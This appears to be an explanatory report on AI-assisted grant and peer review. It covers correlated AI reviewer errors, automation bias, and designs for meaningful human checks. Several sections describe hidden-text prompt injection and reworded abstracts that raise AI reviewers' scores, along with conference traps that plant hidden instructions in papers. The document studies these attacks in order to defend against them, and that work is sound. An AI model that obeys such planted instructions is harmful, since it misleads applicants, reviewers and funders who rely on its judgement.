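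Replacing one human reviewer with an AI may only slightly reduce the variety of a panel's criticisms, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot. A second human reviewer also raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI raised 27.1% of them. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and most of those were correct.

Scores show a similar pattern. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AIs seem to be agreeing about something that people don't see or don't value, though agreement alone isn't a fault, since two good judges should agree. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out across a panel while AI errors accumulate, and that gaming one human reviewer does not transfer to others. That last claim holds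 for a phone call to one reviewer, which won't sway the rest, but it is too strong in general, because a famous name can impress several people at once.

### What several models add against an attack

A funder worried about hidden text should choose the most resistant model before adding others, because some models resist it far better than others. Li and colleagues measured success rates of about two thirds against Gemini-3-Flash, at most 8% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and under 2% against GPT-5.4. If the three failed independently, hidden text would succeed against a majority of them up to about 7% of the time, which is far better than using Gemini alone but worse than using GPT-5.4 alone. Mixing models could still help, since *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on mixed committees of mostly older models succeeded less often as the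 committees grew, from 39% with three members to 19% with seven.

Rewording is harder to stop this way, because an abstract reworded for one model often works on others too. Baumann and colleagues tested their rewrites on three reviewing models, and the rewrites raised more scores than they lowered with each one. An applicant could also tune a proposal against several models at once, which would probably make it work on more of them.

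A funder that uses several models should therefore require at least one person's agreement before approving an application, however many models vote for it. It should also test candidate models on the same manipulated proposals and choose models that fail on different ones. By Kohli's formula, halving the correlation between nine judges' errors, from 0.39 to about 0.20, would make them equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

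## What happens to human judgement when an AI advises the panel?

People who take advice from an AI usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.23 means a randomly chosen result from a combination beats one from the better party alone about 44% of the time.

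| Experiments | Combination against the better of human or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 |

The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help.

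On the earlier estimates, a mid-sized LLM is a somewhat worse grant reviewer than a typical human, so grant panels would be among the cases where combining the two helps. The strongest models may already be better reviewers than a typical human. The −0.23 also slightly understates the value of combinations, because it compares them with whichever party turned out better, which may partly have been luck, while a funder has to choose in advance.

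The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, and its confidence interval overlaps the one from the earlier analysis, so it isn't evidence that teams have got worse. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage.

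Neither analysis looked separately at cases where someone tried to fool the AI. The danger in such cases is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In the earlier example, a trick got past both an AI and an independent reviewer 4% of the time. If the reviewer copies the AI's verdict on 40% of proposals, that rate rises to about 18%.

### Advice with and without reasons

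The experiment closest to grant review took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community to screen 48 real entries on global health. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly varied whether screeners saw no recommendation, a recommendation without reasons, or a recommendation with reasons.

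| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners who agreed without seeing it | After bare advice | After advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The AI's reasons made a clear difference only where screeners had to use their own judgement, which is also where they had the least to check those reasons against. Overall, experts followed the advice about as much as everyone else.

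These figures also give a rough idea of what a manipulator could gain by changing the advice. Suppose a trick makes GPT-4 recommend an entry that it would otherwise fail on a subjective criterion. The entry avoids the harm of unfavourable advice and gains the ten points or so that favourable advice was worth. Its chance of getting past a screener would rise from 56% to about 87% if the advice comes without reasons, and from 44% to about 87% if it comes with them. This is only an extrapolation, because nobody reversed GPT-4's advice in the experiment and favourable advice may help weak entries less than strong ones. Screeners also worked against a timer set to two and a half minutes, which would make anyone rely more on advice.

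The team has changed its account of whether the advice improved decisions between versions. In the first, screeners given advice without reasons chose better entries than those given reasons too or those working without AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI did better than people alone. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, only advice without reasons helped, because screeners who read the reasons rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. In all three versions, adding reasons made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions.

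Other experiments mostly had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but had little effect on accuracy. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In a revision of the study, the differences between the kinds of support just missed statistical significance, and the researchers toned down their conclusions.

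Explanations can still expose a biased model. In experiments reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people reviewing loans were more likely to overrule an AI when its explanation revealed that it had penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A programme officer whose main target is speed may have a similar reason to avoid explanations.

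An explanation is more useful if checking it takes less work than doing the whole task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading test in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. A panel can easily check an AI's claim that a budget omits staff costs if the AI gives the page number, but it can't easily check a claim that a project isn't ambitious enough.

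*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Expertise may help more where there is a right answer, and reviewers have no test comparable to a biopsy to settle whether a proposal is original.

### Why a better AI can get less scrutiny

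A reviewer who has checked 50 sound recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave some of 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at £20, and always finds any error. If the AI errs once in ten proposals, a bonus of £200 for each error found makes checking worthwhile. If it errs once in a hundred, the bonus has to be £2,000. This helps a manipulator, because the AI's good record on honest proposals makes reviewers less alert to a dishonest one.

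A researcher interviewed by the HBS AI Institute suggests adding a few deliberate errors to the AI's output to keep people attentive. In the example, planting five errors per hundred proposals reduces the necessary bonus from £2,000 to about £350. The idea still needs testing, and a funder would have to correct every planted error before it affected a real applicant.

People can also trust an AI too little. A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of whether each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone, because they sometimes overruled it for no good reason. A high rate of overruling therefore doesn't prove that human review works, since reviewers protect a funder only if they overrule wrong advice more often than right advice.

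### Advice about the review

At ICLR 2025, an AI gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, but people still judged the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see its comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

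Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those who weren't selected to receive it. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but Thakkar and colleagues had drawn these cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions. The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

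This arrangement gives a manipulator much less opportunity than the one at MIT Solve. The system read the text of each paper, so a hidden instruction could have reached it. But the reviewer had already read the paper and submitted a score, which the system never saw. To raise that score, the instruction would have had to make the system write a comment that passed the automated quality checks and then changed the reviewer's mind. Nobody tested whether this could happen. The system cost about 50 cents a review, so a funder could afford to do the same, though it would get better reviews without saving any reviewing time.

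### Panels that are already mixed

Many reviewers use AI without telling anyone. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona and colleagues estimated that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate of 10.6% for the same conference, from research that used a different method.

Latona and colleagues also compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one AI-assisted and one not. Where the scores differed, the AI-assisted review gave the higher one 53.4% of the time. The difference is small and may reflect the kind of reviewer who uses AI. But neither the submitting authors nor the organisers knew which papers had benefited.

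A grant panel could be mixed in the same way. A funder may believe it has three independent reviewers when two of them have pasted the proposal into the same chatbot. A trick that works on the chatbot could then win two votes. Banning AI doesn't remove this risk, because reviewers can break the ban, as some ICML reviewers admitted doing.

### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

In 2026 the organisers of ICML used prompt injection against their own reviewers. In the papers they sent out, they hid an instruction for any LLM to include certain phrases in its review. A reviewer who read the paper would not normally see the instruction, but one who fed the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit a review containing the phrases.

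*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers were detected using LLMs despite a ban. The papers belonged to 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in return for submitting. *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* quotes the organisers' total of 506 detected reviewers. Of these, 51 had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and ICML deleted all the reviews they had written. The organisers did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

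These 506 cases are good evidence that people pass on the output of a manipulated AI. In each case, an instruction hidden in the paper made the chatbot add stock phrases to its output, and the reviewer submitted them in an official review, either without noticing or without caring. An author's hidden request for praise could have influenced a review in the same way. But a stock phrase is easier to overlook than an undeserved 9 out of 10, and reviewers who noticed and deleted the phrases would have escaped detection. The trap therefore can't show what share of reviewers would catch a manipulated verdict.

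Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap is easy to avoid and mainly catches careless copying. It probably missed most of the forbidden use. In the separate comparison, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. If 5,000 reviewers were under the ban, which seems a modest estimate for a conference with about 25,000 submissions, the same rate would amount to more than 1,100 people.

The method can lead to false accusations if honest reviewers are likely to use the hidden phrases by chance. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large AI conference, copied the method later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that its phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. If an honest reviewer had a one in 100 chance of using each of two such phrases,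 independently, one in 10,000 would use both. Among 75,000 honest reviews, that would produce seven or eight false accusations. Organisers can avoid this by using rarer phrases or requiring more of them.

Some NeurIPS reviewers objected to the trap itself. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that assuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called it a poor mechanism that blamed reviewers for wider problems. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers at ICML had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted reviews.

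A more practical problem is that the hidden text can mislead human reviewers, as it did Auer. He sometimes converts papers to Word, which made the text visible, and he first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who wrote in not to penalise the papers, but others may have marked an honest author down without asking. A grant applicant in that position might never learn why the proposal failed. A funder that runs an AI evaluator would also need to give it a copy without the hidden text.

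Software that recognises AI-written text works without planting anything, but it can also lead to false accusations. NeurIPS organisers cite audits that put the false-positive rate of one such detector, Pangram, below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would still wrongly flag 75 of 75,000 human-written reviews. Detectors also can't show whether a reviewer used AI to judge the paper or only to draft the review.

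For its 2026 conference, ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A funder with the same rule could use honest disclosures to identify reviews that might share a weakness, but a reviewer who has done none of the reading has good reason not to disclose.

### Could manipulation ever help?

The threat of manipulation might push referees who rely on a poor AI to read papers themselves again. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) explores this idea with an economic model. In the model, AI reviews take referees almost no effort, so they may delegate completely. If the AI is bad at judging quality, acceptance becomes weak evidence of a paper's quality, and the market for papers collapses.

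Now suppose authors can hide instructions in their papers and referees detect them some of the time. At intermediate rates of detection, only authors with weak papers take the risk, so a detected instruction is evidence that the paper is weak. Referees respond by reading some papers themselves and delegating the rest to the AI, which can keep the market going. Very strong detection would remove this benefit, presumably because nobody would try to cheat and referees would go back to relying on the low-quality AI.

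In a made-up example, 50 of 100 papers are weak, and 20 of the weak papers contain a hidden instruction. Referees catch and reject ten of those 20, so good papers make up 50 of the remaining 90, or 56%, instead of half. If 20 good papers had also contained hidden instructions, and referees had caught and rejected ten of them too, the share would still be half, and catching the instructions would not have helped separate good papers from weak ones.

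The result therefore depends on good authors staying honest, which is doubtful. ICML found hidden instructions in several papers it had accepted in 2025. An author with a sound paper may cheat because rivals do, or because reviewers seem arbitrary. The model also covers only hidden instructions, and a referee would learn much less by looking for reworded abstracts.

Referees must also care enough about the outcome to change how they work. Many reviewers are anonymous and unpaid, and a bad decision has no consequences for them. Even in the model, the benefit of manipulation disappears once the AI is of intermediate or high quality, and strong detection becomes the best policy. LLMs that perform nearly as well as a typical reviewer may already have passed that point. If a funder finds that its AI is poor enough for manipulation to help, it would do better to stop using the AI.

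### What makes a human check real

Governments often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and raised two objections. First, people mostly can't provide this oversight, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the requirement makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

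Green wrote before LLMs were common in offices, but the later experiments largely support the first objection. They don't show that human checks are useless, since people working with AI still do better on average than people alone. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before approval.

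A grant panel is more likely to be an effective check on an AI if reviewers record their own scores before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance on it, although people liked those designs least. Recording first scores also lets the funder see how they change after reviewers see the AI's. If several reviewers raise a proposal from 3 to 5 after seeing the AI's 6, someone should examine what led the AI to give that score.

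Reviewers also need enough time to disagree with the AI. The two men who used ChatGPT to cut American humanities grants read none of the applications. If the "la Caixa" Foundation's two checkers had both spent half an hour on each of the 122 proposals flagged in 2025, they would have needed a total of 122 hours. A funder that can't spare that much time has no real human check on its rejections.

Checkers also need the power to overrule the AI. The acting chairman of the humanities endowment asked for some of the grants to be spared, and was refused. Paperwork can weaken that power too. If an official has to write a page to overrule the AI but only tick a box to agree with it, most will tick the box when they are tired or rushed. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive.

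Finally, the funder has to measure how often its checkers catch wrong advice. It could take 40 old proposals, reverse the AI's recommendations, and mix them into a practice round under normal time limits. If the checkers catch only ten of the 40, they probably catch between 14% and 40% of wrong advice overall, so they miss most of it. Green's proposal would require the funder to run such a test before the first real application arrived, and a result like that would count against using the AI at all.
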